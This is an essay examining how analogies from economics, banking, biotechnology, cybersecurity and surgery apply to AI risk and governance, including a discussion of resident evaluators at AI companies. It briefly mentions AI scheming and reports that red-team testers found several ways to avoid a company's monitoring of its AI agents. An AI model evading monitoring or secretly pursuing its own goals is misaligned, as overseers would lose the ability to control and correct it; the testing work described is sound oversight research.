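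Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why imperfect monitoring should give an agent any rent at all. In the simple example, the manager earns a rent only because the owner can't impose a fine. If she could pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure, the manager would still be willing to work hard but would earn exactly 10 on average, so the rent would disappear. Competition wouldn't remove it, because a manager who offered to work for a bonus of 20 would prefer to slack. An AI has no savings to lose, so it may be more like the manager who can't be fined. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages, but withholding it would punish only an AI that wanted it.

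Another reply to Armstrong is that legal contracts are irrelevant, since developers control an AI by training its motives. That raises a problem economists know well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's goal to a contract that doesn't cover every situation, such as one for a crop of peas that doesn't say what happens if the peas are rotten. Farmers and buyers can rely on courts and customs to fill the gap, but an AI has only what it learned in training and might fill it in a way its developers would hate.

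This use of the principal-agent problem depends much less than Hanson's on AIs resembling human agents, because it borrows a question from economics but not the answer. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) does something similar with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that concepts AI researchers have recently named, such as "deferred subversion", already exist in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. Shared concepts may save researchers some work, but they don't guarantee that a bonus plan that works on managers will work on an AI.

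### Is intelligence like oil?

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still be bad for everyone else. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effects of such AI to the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals serve their citizens badly. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its people, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to have the same incentives, but stronger.

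Suppose a government spends 10 on schools and this raises people's wages by 50. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, it gets 15 back, which is more than it spent. If AI does most of the work, the same schooling might raise wages by only 20. The government then gets 6 back and loses money. It may still pay for the schools because voters insist or ministers care about children, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

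The term "resource curse" refers to two claims. One is that countries rich in resources grow more slowly. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported this pattern in 1995, but later research has weakened the evidence for it. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov reviewed 43 studies in 2016. About 40 per cent of the studies found that resources harm growth, 40 per cent found no effect and 20 per cent found a benefit. A country can also depend heavily on mining because its other industries are weak, in which case mining may not be the cause of its slow growth.

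The intelligence curse depends more on the other claim, that resource income makes governments less accountable. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which exported a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. That alone doesn't show that oil was responsible, since the Gulf monarchies were undemocratic before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in about the 1970s, when governments took control of it from the foreign companies that had been keeping much of the profit.

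If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. Today it goes to companies, and governments still get most of their revenue from people who work. The comparison with oil states would fit much better if a government came to depend on taxes from a few AI companies. Timing also matters, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence gives some support to strengthening institutions before AI income arrives, but it is too mixed to support a prediction that governments will abandon their citizens.

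AI also differs from oil in a way that could make the curse worse. An oil state needs people to guard the wells and put down revolts, and a ruler who neglects those people takes a risk. Oil can only pay for soldiers, but sufficiently capable AI might replace them. Oil states give no evidence of what rulers would do without that risk. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues from AI's own features instead, describing an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions because it can automate thinking and spread across the globe.

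Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and that people would lose control of it before its owners could neglect anyone. These readers disputed the assumption that AI will be obedient, which is built into the comparison with oil because oil has no goals of its own. If they are right, the problem described by the comparison will not have time to arise.

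### How bank failures spread

In 2011 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May used ideas from ecology and the study of epidemics to explain banking crises. Their article in *Nature* is a good example of how to apply ideas to a new field, because it describes exactly what passes between banks, namely financial losses.

Imagine a set of identical banks with assets of 100 each. Each has lent 20 to other banks and borrowed 20 from them, and each has capital of 5, which is the most it can lose before it fails. One of them loses 16 on bad mortgages. Its own capital absorbs 5, and the banks that lent to it lose the other 11. What happens next depends on how many of them there are:

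- A single lender loses all 11 and fails. It passes a loss of 6 on to its own lender, which also fails.
- Two lenders lose 5.5 each, and both fail.
- Three lenders lose less than 4 each, and all survive.

In an epidemic, an infected person with more contacts infects more people, but extra lenders to a bank can stop its failure from spreading because they share the loss. Someone who simply applied the epidemic equations to banks would miss this. Haldane and May also considered how trouble can spread when a struggling bank sells its assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets at every other bank.

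Regulators have figures for banks' capital and loans, so researchers can check these ideas. Craig Furfine used records of overnight lending between American banks to simulate what would happen if one failed, and reported in 2003 that the risk of a chain of failures was small. In the crisis of 2008, panic and falling prices seem to have done more harm than unpaid loans between banks. The Reserve Primary Fund, which many investors treated as no riskier than cash, had only about 1 per cent of its assets in the debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers, but its loss was enough to start a run on similar funds.

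The evidence therefore gives less support to the part of the theory that most resembles infection. The physicist Neil Johnson warned in the same issue of *Nature* that proposing policy by analogy is risky. Haldane and May drew one of their proposals from disease control. Health workers can target people who would infect many others, and Haldane and May proposed that regulators similarly require the largest safety margins from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Regulators have since required extra capital from the largest banks, but they were discussing that reform before the article appeared, and the case for it rests on what happens when large banks fail, not on the comparison with disease.

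People who warn that AI failures could spread like a banking crisis rarely specify what the loss would be, or how much of it each system could absorb. Without those two figures, nobody can calculate where a failure would stop. Companies that rely on the same AI model may be more like banks that bought the same bad mortgages, in that they can all fail at once without one failure causing another.

### AI as a cause of financial trouble

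If those companies are banks, a fault in the model could help start a real financial crisis. This is a claim about what AI might do to the financial system, and its truth doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a bank.

Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, made a claim of this kind in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026. The Board watches for dangers to global markets. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports his warning that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. This could damage confidence across the market, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

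Each step of Bailey's argument can be checked directly. Security researchers can test whether AI finds flaws faster than banks repair them, and regulators can count how many banks use the same supplier. The letter recommends remedies for banks, such as fixing flaws faster and preparing to rebuild their systems from bare machines. These would help in a cyberattack but would not make an AI model behave as its developers intend. Somebody who thinks AI companies resemble banks would instead look for remedies inside the AI companies.

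### Resident examiners for AI companies

Amodei suggested one such remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and he cited the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. Brian Peters compared AI with bank regulation in a newsletter the same month. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had started work there, and compared the team's role to that of resident bank examiners. The team's six members have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

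Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The public is in the same position here as the owner who knows less than her manager. Bank examiners can reduce such a gap because they have legal powers to make banks cooperate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners in the largest ones full time.

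| | Resident examiners in a large American bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The law lets them see the bank's records and question its officers under oath | Anthropic grants it by agreement |
| If staff obstruct them | Obstruction is a crime | METR can complain publicly or leave |
| If they find a serious problem | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove managers | METR can report it |
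| Money | The agency charges banks compulsory fees | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | METR can publish, with redactions |

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. He said that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. He called the comparison of METR to bank regulators a malicious lie.

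Gyges is right about authority, and the difference is critical if the conclusion is that evaluators could restrain Anthropic against its will. But Amodei cited banking only as a precedent for putting outsiders among a company's staff. Gyges also exaggerates when he writes that examiners will send bankers to prison. They can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but only a court can imprison anyone.

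The complaint that six evaluators are too few is weaker than it looks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had about 110 resident examiners for roughly 260,000 employees, or one for every 2,400. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so six evaluators probably give it a higher ratio. But headcount may be the wrong measure for a company where AI agents do much of the work. The 110 examiners also did not prevent JPMorgan from losing about $6 billion that year on trades in its London office.

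Taking money from the companies they inspect doesn't by itself make inspectors biased. American banks also pay for their own supervision, but they can't refuse to pay, which protects the examiners. Anthropic could stop giving METR free use of its models, but METR has plenty of other support. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Gyges traces some of METR's earlier funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. A bank examiner with similar ties would face questions under conflict-of-interest rules.

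METR's biggest advantage over bank examiners is that it can speak publicly. Bank regulators keep their findings secret, partly because news of a weak bank could start a run. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can remove some of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

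METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That judgement rested on about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks' work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A bank examiner's report doesn't have to persuade the public, because the examiner's agency can act on it.

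Outsiders with access but no legal power can still have an effect. In October 2026 METR reported the results of a three-week test, carried out with Redwood, of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The testers found several ways to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It may have planned to do so anyway, but outsiders at least learned about the gap from the test.

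Evidence from banking suggests that supervision works when regulators put effort into it. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that American banks which received more attention from supervisors made safer loans than similar banks and didn't grow more slowly. But those supervisors had legal powers, so we can't infer from this what METR will achieve without them. Legal powers also don't help if regulators hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The supervisors could have forced the bank to act sooner. If Anthropic left METR's warnings unresolved, METR could publish that fact, but it would need a new law to do more.

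## How well have past comparisons between technologies held up?

It is too early to know whether resident evaluators will do for AI companies what resident examiners do for banks. Some older comparisons were made decades ago, so we can check whether they held up. Governments prepared for nanotechnology as if it were genetically modified food, and for cyberattacks as if they would resemble Pearl Harbor. AI researchers tried to govern themselves as biologists had in 1975. Surgeons adopted checklists from aviation, and researchers have measured the results in more than 200,000 operations.

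### Nanotechnology as the next GM food

Nanotechnology means working with materials less than about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Around 2003, as governments began to spend heavily on it, officials and scholars worried that it would become "the next GM", a reference to genetically modified food. Many Europeans had turned against GM food in the late 1990s. Supermarkets took it off their shelves, and the European Union approved no new GM crops for about six years. Nanotechnology looked similar because it was new, industry was promoting it, and its risks were uncertain and invisible. People predicted that the public would reject it too unless governments listened to concerns early.

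*The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) describes how this comparison helped launch public discussions and social research in Europe and the United States. But the backlash mostly did not come. In American polls in 2006 and 2009, about two thirds of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, although by 2009 shops were selling about 1,000 products that supposedly used it. The main exception was France, where protesters disrupted a series of official debates in 2009 and 2010.

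The public discussions seem unlikely to have prevented a backlash, because they involved few people and could hardly have reassured a public that had barely heard of nanotechnology. If they did prevent one, the warning was useful even though it didn't come true. The difference between the products probably mattered more. People ate GM food, could look for it on labels and saw little benefit in it. Nanotechnology is defined by the size of what it works with, and companies use it in sunscreen, tennis rackets and computer chips, so there was no obvious thing to boycott.

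Ronald Sandler and W. D. Kay warned in 2006 that comparing nanotechnology to GM food overstated the chance of a backlash. They also thought the comparison encouraged misconceptions about why governments should involve the public. An official who remembers GM food as a public relations disaster will tend to treat consultation as a way of winning acceptance.

Many people also got the history of GM food wrong, describing it as early enthusiasm that turned to disgust. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) relays the scholar Arie Rip's objection that genetic engineering had critics from the beginning.

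Members of the public and officials often drew opposite lessons from the campaign against GM food. Schwarz-Plaschg found that the public tended to see it as a success, because citizens had stopped something that powerful companies wanted. In one Austrian discussion of nanotechnology in food, participants made 11 comparisons, five of them with GM food, and used each of the five to make a different point.

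A narrower comparison, between carbon nanotubes and asbestos, held up better. Some scientists noticed that carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres, are shaped like asbestos fibres. Long, stiff asbestos fibres cause disease because the body's cleaning cells can't swallow them, so the fibres stay in the lining of the lungs and inflame it. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into mice and found that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic.

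Schwarz-Plaschg notes that the asbestos comparison brought funding for toxicity research before anyone had evidence of harm. She also thinks it narrowed the debate to health and environmental risks, at the expense of wider questions about what the technology was for. But the comparison was a good reason to run an experiment, because it suggested a mechanism that scientists could test. The experiment also showed the comparison's limits, since most nanomaterials are not long, stiff fibres.

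### Waiting for a cyber Pearl Harbor

Americans have warned since 1991 of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Government Executive (1997) reported that Pentagon advisers had used the phrase in a report that recommended spending $3 billion over five years to protect military computers and networks. In 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, predicted an attack that would kill people and "paralyze and shock the nation", according to RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn’t* (2020). The comparison relied on one similarity, that an enemy could again strike vital American assets without warning.

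*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces its title phrase through 25 years of debate. The phrase almost always meant a physical catastrophe caused by an attack on infrastructure such as the power grid. The warnings came mainly from government officials, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated them uncritically. Then, in 2016, Russia interfered in the American presidential election by leaking stolen emails and running fake social media accounts.

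Attackers have since disrupted infrastructure, though never on the scale Panetta described. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. In 2021 a criminal attack led Colonial to shut its pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. So it was right to protect infrastructure, but the comparison gave a poor idea of what most attackers would do.

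A cyberattack differs from Pearl Harbor mainly in what the attacker gains. Japan wanted to destroy ships that could interfere with its conquests. A cyberattack that blacked out American cities would leave most of the armed forces able to retaliate. Stealing secrets or leaking emails, by contrast, is useful to a rival and unlikely to start a war.

In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that the comparison did harm because constant worry about doomsday made it harder to see actual threats. They quote James Lewis, a security analyst, who said that the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. But they also note that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress only months before the election attacks that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real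 threat. Clapper was right about the threat and Russia still succeeded, so a misleading comparison can't be the whole explanation.

Officials also had reasons to keep using the phrase even if they didn't believe it. CyberScoop reports that they have used such language to try to amplify their message or get money from Congress, though some former intelligence officials now wonder whether it has worked.

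### Cyber conflict as a nuclear standoff

The political scientist Joseph Nye was more careful with another comparison from war, between cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. His *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) began with the differences. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but malicious code can go unnoticed for months and may be hard to trace. A small group can rent the means to attack a website, while nuclear material is very hard to get. Nye also cited Martin Libicki's estimate that, at worst, losing our computer networks would return us to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return us to the Stone Age.

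Nye thought governments could still learn from nuclear history how they come to understand a new technology. In one lesson, he compared the roughly 30 minutes' warning that military leaders expected of a nuclear attack with the 300 milliseconds a computer might have between detecting hostile code and having to disarm it. No official can approve a response that quickly, so governments need to decide in advance what the computer may do. This advice depends only on how little time there is, so it would be just as sound if cyberattacks and nuclear weapons had nothing else in common.

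Nye also forecast that cyber war and cyber terrorism, which in 2011 cost the United States less than espionage and crime, might become greater threats over the next decade or so. He was partly right about war, since the costly malware of 2017 came out of Russia's conflict with Ukraine. But terrorists carried out no comparable attack in that decade, and criminals remained a bigger problem. The forecast was too cautious to be a strong test, because a small threat can grow a good deal and still be small.

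Nye had become more critical of the nuclear comparison by the time he wrote *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He called it misleading because much of what happens in cyberspace is more like crime, which governments try to deter but never eliminate. If a country stops 99 per cent of 1,000 attacks, ten succeed, which is a nuisance if they are frauds but a catastrophe if they are nuclear missiles. A government that judges its cyber defences by the nuclear standard will conclude that deterrence has failed when it is working fairly well.

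Comparing cyberattacks with crime also suggests more remedies. Besides threatening punishment, a government can make attacks harder, make itself useful enough to a rival that an attack would hurt both, or encourage taboos against certain targets. Nye points out that the last three can work even when nobody can identify the attacker.

### Biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to insert DNA from an animal tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend several kinds of experiment. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They ended the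 pause and agreed on safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

People have cited Asilomar ever since as proof that scientists can govern themselves. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined whether it held lessons for AI safety. By her account, everyone observed the pause, although some scientists thought it unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, then made the rules a condition of its grants. As scientists learned more, they relaxed the rules.

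But Grace also concluded that the dangers had been "close to non-existent". Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can agree to hold back, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their rules would have prevented a disaster. Grace gives the example of a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month. Better procedures that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm if each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

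In 2015 Grace saw two important differences between the biologists' effort and work on AI risk. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, whereas people working on AI safety were preparing for dangers at least 15 years away. Leading biologists had also organised the effort themselves, while AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk. The comparison fits better in both respects now that companies delay models because of problems found in tests, and Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly about extinction.

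The conditions that made the biologists' restraint work are harder to find in AI. Their field was small, one funder could enforce the rules, and they feared the consequences of doing nothing. On the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold them liable for an accident, and the next day they produced their recommendations. Many also hoped to keep Congress from regulating them.

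According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg himself stressed another difference, that most of the biologists worked for public institutions, while most AI scientists work for private companies. This matters, but perhaps less than it seems to. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities, though nobody required them to. They had the money to invest in safety, and the rules let them keep developing their products. An AI company that stops training new models gives up much more than those companies did by following the rules.

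It was probably also hard for biologists to benefit from secretly breaking the pause, because they could get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would have revealed the cheating. An AI company, however, can sell a model without disclosing how it was trained.

### Asilomar again, for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers and executives to the same conference centre. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions about managing AI and tried to distil them into principles. The meeting ended with 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

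Blue and Hogan observe in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) that the AI meeting reversed the order of events in biology. The biologists stopped their experiments before they negotiated rules. The Future of Life Institute published its principles in 2017 and called for a pause only in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company paused. The principles were voluntary, and no funder was prepared to withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

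Blue and Hogan mainly object that Asilomar was a poor model to begin with, because it let people who stood to gain from a technology decide which of its risks deserved discussion. The 1975 meeting deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Some of its organisers came to doubt that it could be repeated. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, participants agreed that the old approach no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become polarised and too much money was at stake. An attempt to use the Asilomar approach for stem-cell research also failed. According to an explanation Grace reports, that dispute was about ethics, which experts could not settle by assessing laboratory risks.

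Historians still disagree about whether the 1975 Asilomar meeting was a success. At its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In the first, scientists behaved responsibly; in the second, they disrupted useful research for nothing; and in the third, they were protecting themselves from regulation. Some evidence supports each account, so anyone who proposes "an Asilomar for AI" should specify which result they hope to repeat.

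*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) presents an AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists faced a version of this problem and solved it for seven months. Their example makes a short, limited pause more believable, but we can learn little from it about a long pause among companies that have spent billions of dollars to get ahead.

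### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

Nobody ran a controlled trial of Asilomar, but researchers have measured the effects of surgeons adopting checklists from aviation. In 1935 a prototype American bomber crashed because its experienced crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Test pilots then wrote a checklist, and checklists became routine in aviation. Surgeons also do complicated work in which a skilled team can forget a simple step, such as giving antibiotics in time, so the World Health Organization developed a 19-item checklist for surgery.

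In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a trial of a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a study comparing the three months before hospitals there introduced one with the three months after.

| | Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Urbach and colleagues, 2014 |
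|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance, though the checklist may still have had an effect there. Urbach's figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, and a 20 per cent fall would have meant roughly 150 fewer deaths in three months. But they rule out the halving that the first study had led people to expect.

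Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, the hospitals in rich countries began with fewer deaths and improved less than those in poorer countries. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the 2009 study, local teams trained the staff and encouraged them to use it. Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but staff can tick the boxes without stopping to talk. An American programme supports this explanation. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in 74 veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams, using methods from aviation as well as checklists, compared with 7 per cent in 34 hospitals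 that had not yet had the training. Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

In aviation, the checklist is one part of a system. Airlines train crews to use it, one pilot reads out each item and another answers, and an airline can ground a pilot who skips it. Pilots also risk their own lives in a crash, whereas surgeons are not in physical danger if an operation goes wrong, and a nurse may hesitate to interrupt a senior surgeon. The printed list is the easiest part of the aviation system to copy, but in Bartha's terms, the prior association was between crews' behaviour and fewer accidents.

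The AI researchers who met at Asilomar made a similar mistake. They copied the biologists by inviting experts to the same venue and publishing principles, but they had no equivalent of the funder that enforced the biologists' rules. Anyone who proposes borrowing a practice for AI should therefore find out why people followed it in its original setting, and whether AI companies would have the same reason.

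### Are many cases better than one?

Each of these stories could be an exception, and together they are an unreliable sample because people remember comparisons that failed badly or succeeded famously. Even if comparisons guided policy well half the time, three chosen at random would have a one-in-eight chance of all being misleading.

Forecasters try to avoid relying on one story by using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often something happens. An insurer can't know whether a particular house will burn down, but it can count fires in thousands of similar houses. Deciding which houses are similar is difficult. The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that every person belongs to many groups with different death rates. A 50-year-old man might be a smoker, a marathon runner and a miner, and his estimated chance of reaching 60 depends on which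 group the forecaster uses.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. That works for house fires. For AI that can do most intellectual work, the narrowest class is empty, and the wider ones disagree:

| Class that AI might belong to | What happened in past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Large economic effects took decades | Society will have time to adapt |
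| Services that run on existing phones and networks | Some gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years | People will start using it very quickly |
| New technologies that frightened scientists, such as recombinant DNA | Several feared disasters never came | The fears may be exaggerated |
| Encounters between societies of very unequal power | The weaker society often lost its land or independence | People may lose control |

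The choice between these classes depends on the conclusion we want to draw and on what caused the outcome in each class, rather than on which class AI resembles most. The structured forecasts of pay disputes and takeover bids described earlier were easier to make because the experts could find past cases of the same kind.

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to build reference classes for questions about AI. One class covers early attempts to deal with a future danger, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction. For each case, the group asks how well it fits the class, whether the effort succeeded and, if not, why.

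Another project, led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, counted sudden jumps in technological progress and measured each by how many years of ordinary progress it equalled. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 500, the jump would equal 100 years of progress. By 2020 the group had examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly equalled more than a century of progress. They included the first telegraph message across the Atlantic in 1858, the atomic bomb in 1945 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

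These cases show that technology doesn't always advance gradually. They don't show how likely a jump in AI is, because the group chose many of the trends after hearing that they might contain jumps. A technical jump can also have little effect on society. The 1858 telegraph cable failed after about three weeks, and there was no lasting one until 1866. The *Great Eastern*, a ship so large that it counts as another of the ten jumps, lost money as a passenger liner before it laid the 1866 cable.

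### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the first class in the table. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even transformative technologies as "normal" and compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separated four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers find better methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. The first stage can move very fast while the last takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example was a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

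Electricity is their best example of a slow last stage. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. It took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and every machine had to stand close enough to connect to the shaft. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large motor and gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the order of the work.

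Reorganisation matters because speeding up one task doesn't shorten the others. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in a software project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project still takes 73 per cent as long as before, because the meetings, decisions and testing take as long as they did. If AI could speed up 95 per cent of the work by the same factor, the project would take about 15 per cent as long. The comparison with electricity is therefore strongest while people still have to do a large part of the work.

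Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project disputed this point in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They noted that individual doctors, lawyers and officials had begun using chatbots before their employers reorganized any work around them. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adapted. Electric motors did not help redesign factories or invent better motors. If AI can help redesign workplaces and develop better AI, it lacks the bottleneck that slowed electrification.

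In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that AI's effects could be large and hard to predict, and distinguished having access to a tool from changing how one works. In November 2025 they and several of their opponents published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Their dispute is therefore largely about whether such AI is near, which the history of electricity can't settle.

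AI use has spread far faster than electricity did. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. That is about one person in seven, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light about 18 years after Edison's power station opened. The main difference is that homes needed new wires, while most of ChatGPT's users already had a phone and an internet connection.

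This refutes a prediction that few people would use AI for decades, which Narayanan and Kapoor had not made. They pointed out in 2025 that many Americans used AI for only a small part of their working hours. A better test is whether organisations that use AI heavily get much more done. Google DeepMind should be an easy case, since its staff know the technology well and need no persuading to try it. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It also reported that the company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress.

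That result resembles a factory that has bought an electric motor but kept its old shaft. But METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a November interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. If such gains keep growing, electricity will become a less useful comparison for predicting progress inside AI companies, even if hospitals and banks still take years to change.

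As with the comparison with Covid, slow adoption by businesses is a poor guide to how soon criminals could misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stronger defences, such as better computer security, can limit the damage. But the slow spread of electric motors can't be used to estimate whether people will build those defences in time.

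## Should AI risk arguments do without analogies?

If we can't infer from the history of electric motors whether people will defend themselves against the misuse of AI, it makes sense to study the defences directly. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, gave similar advice for the whole debate about AI risk. He thought people should largely stop relying on analogies and argue from detailed claims about AI systems.

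Barnett collected ten comparisons by writers and researchers, including ones that likened AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and an unseen actress playing a friendly character for now. He did not object to such comparisons as illustrations. His first complaint was that people mistake them for models. Someone who hears that AI is like an alien comes away with a picture of how it will behave, although nobody has worked out why it would behave that way.

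Barnett's second complaint was that people choose comparisons for the image they evoke. On a podcast, Ajeya Cotra had repeated the idea that making AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows how a well-raised creature could turn on its owner. But the example doesn't show that AI probably will turn on us, and a golden retriever would have suggested the opposite.

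Barnett also noticed that people who warn about AI are good at finding flaws in comparisons they dislike. Cotra had rejected the comparison with Google Maps because engineers decide what Google Maps should do and code it, while nobody writes an AI model's behaviour that way. Barnett agreed with her and wanted people to examine the chimpanzee comparison just as closely.

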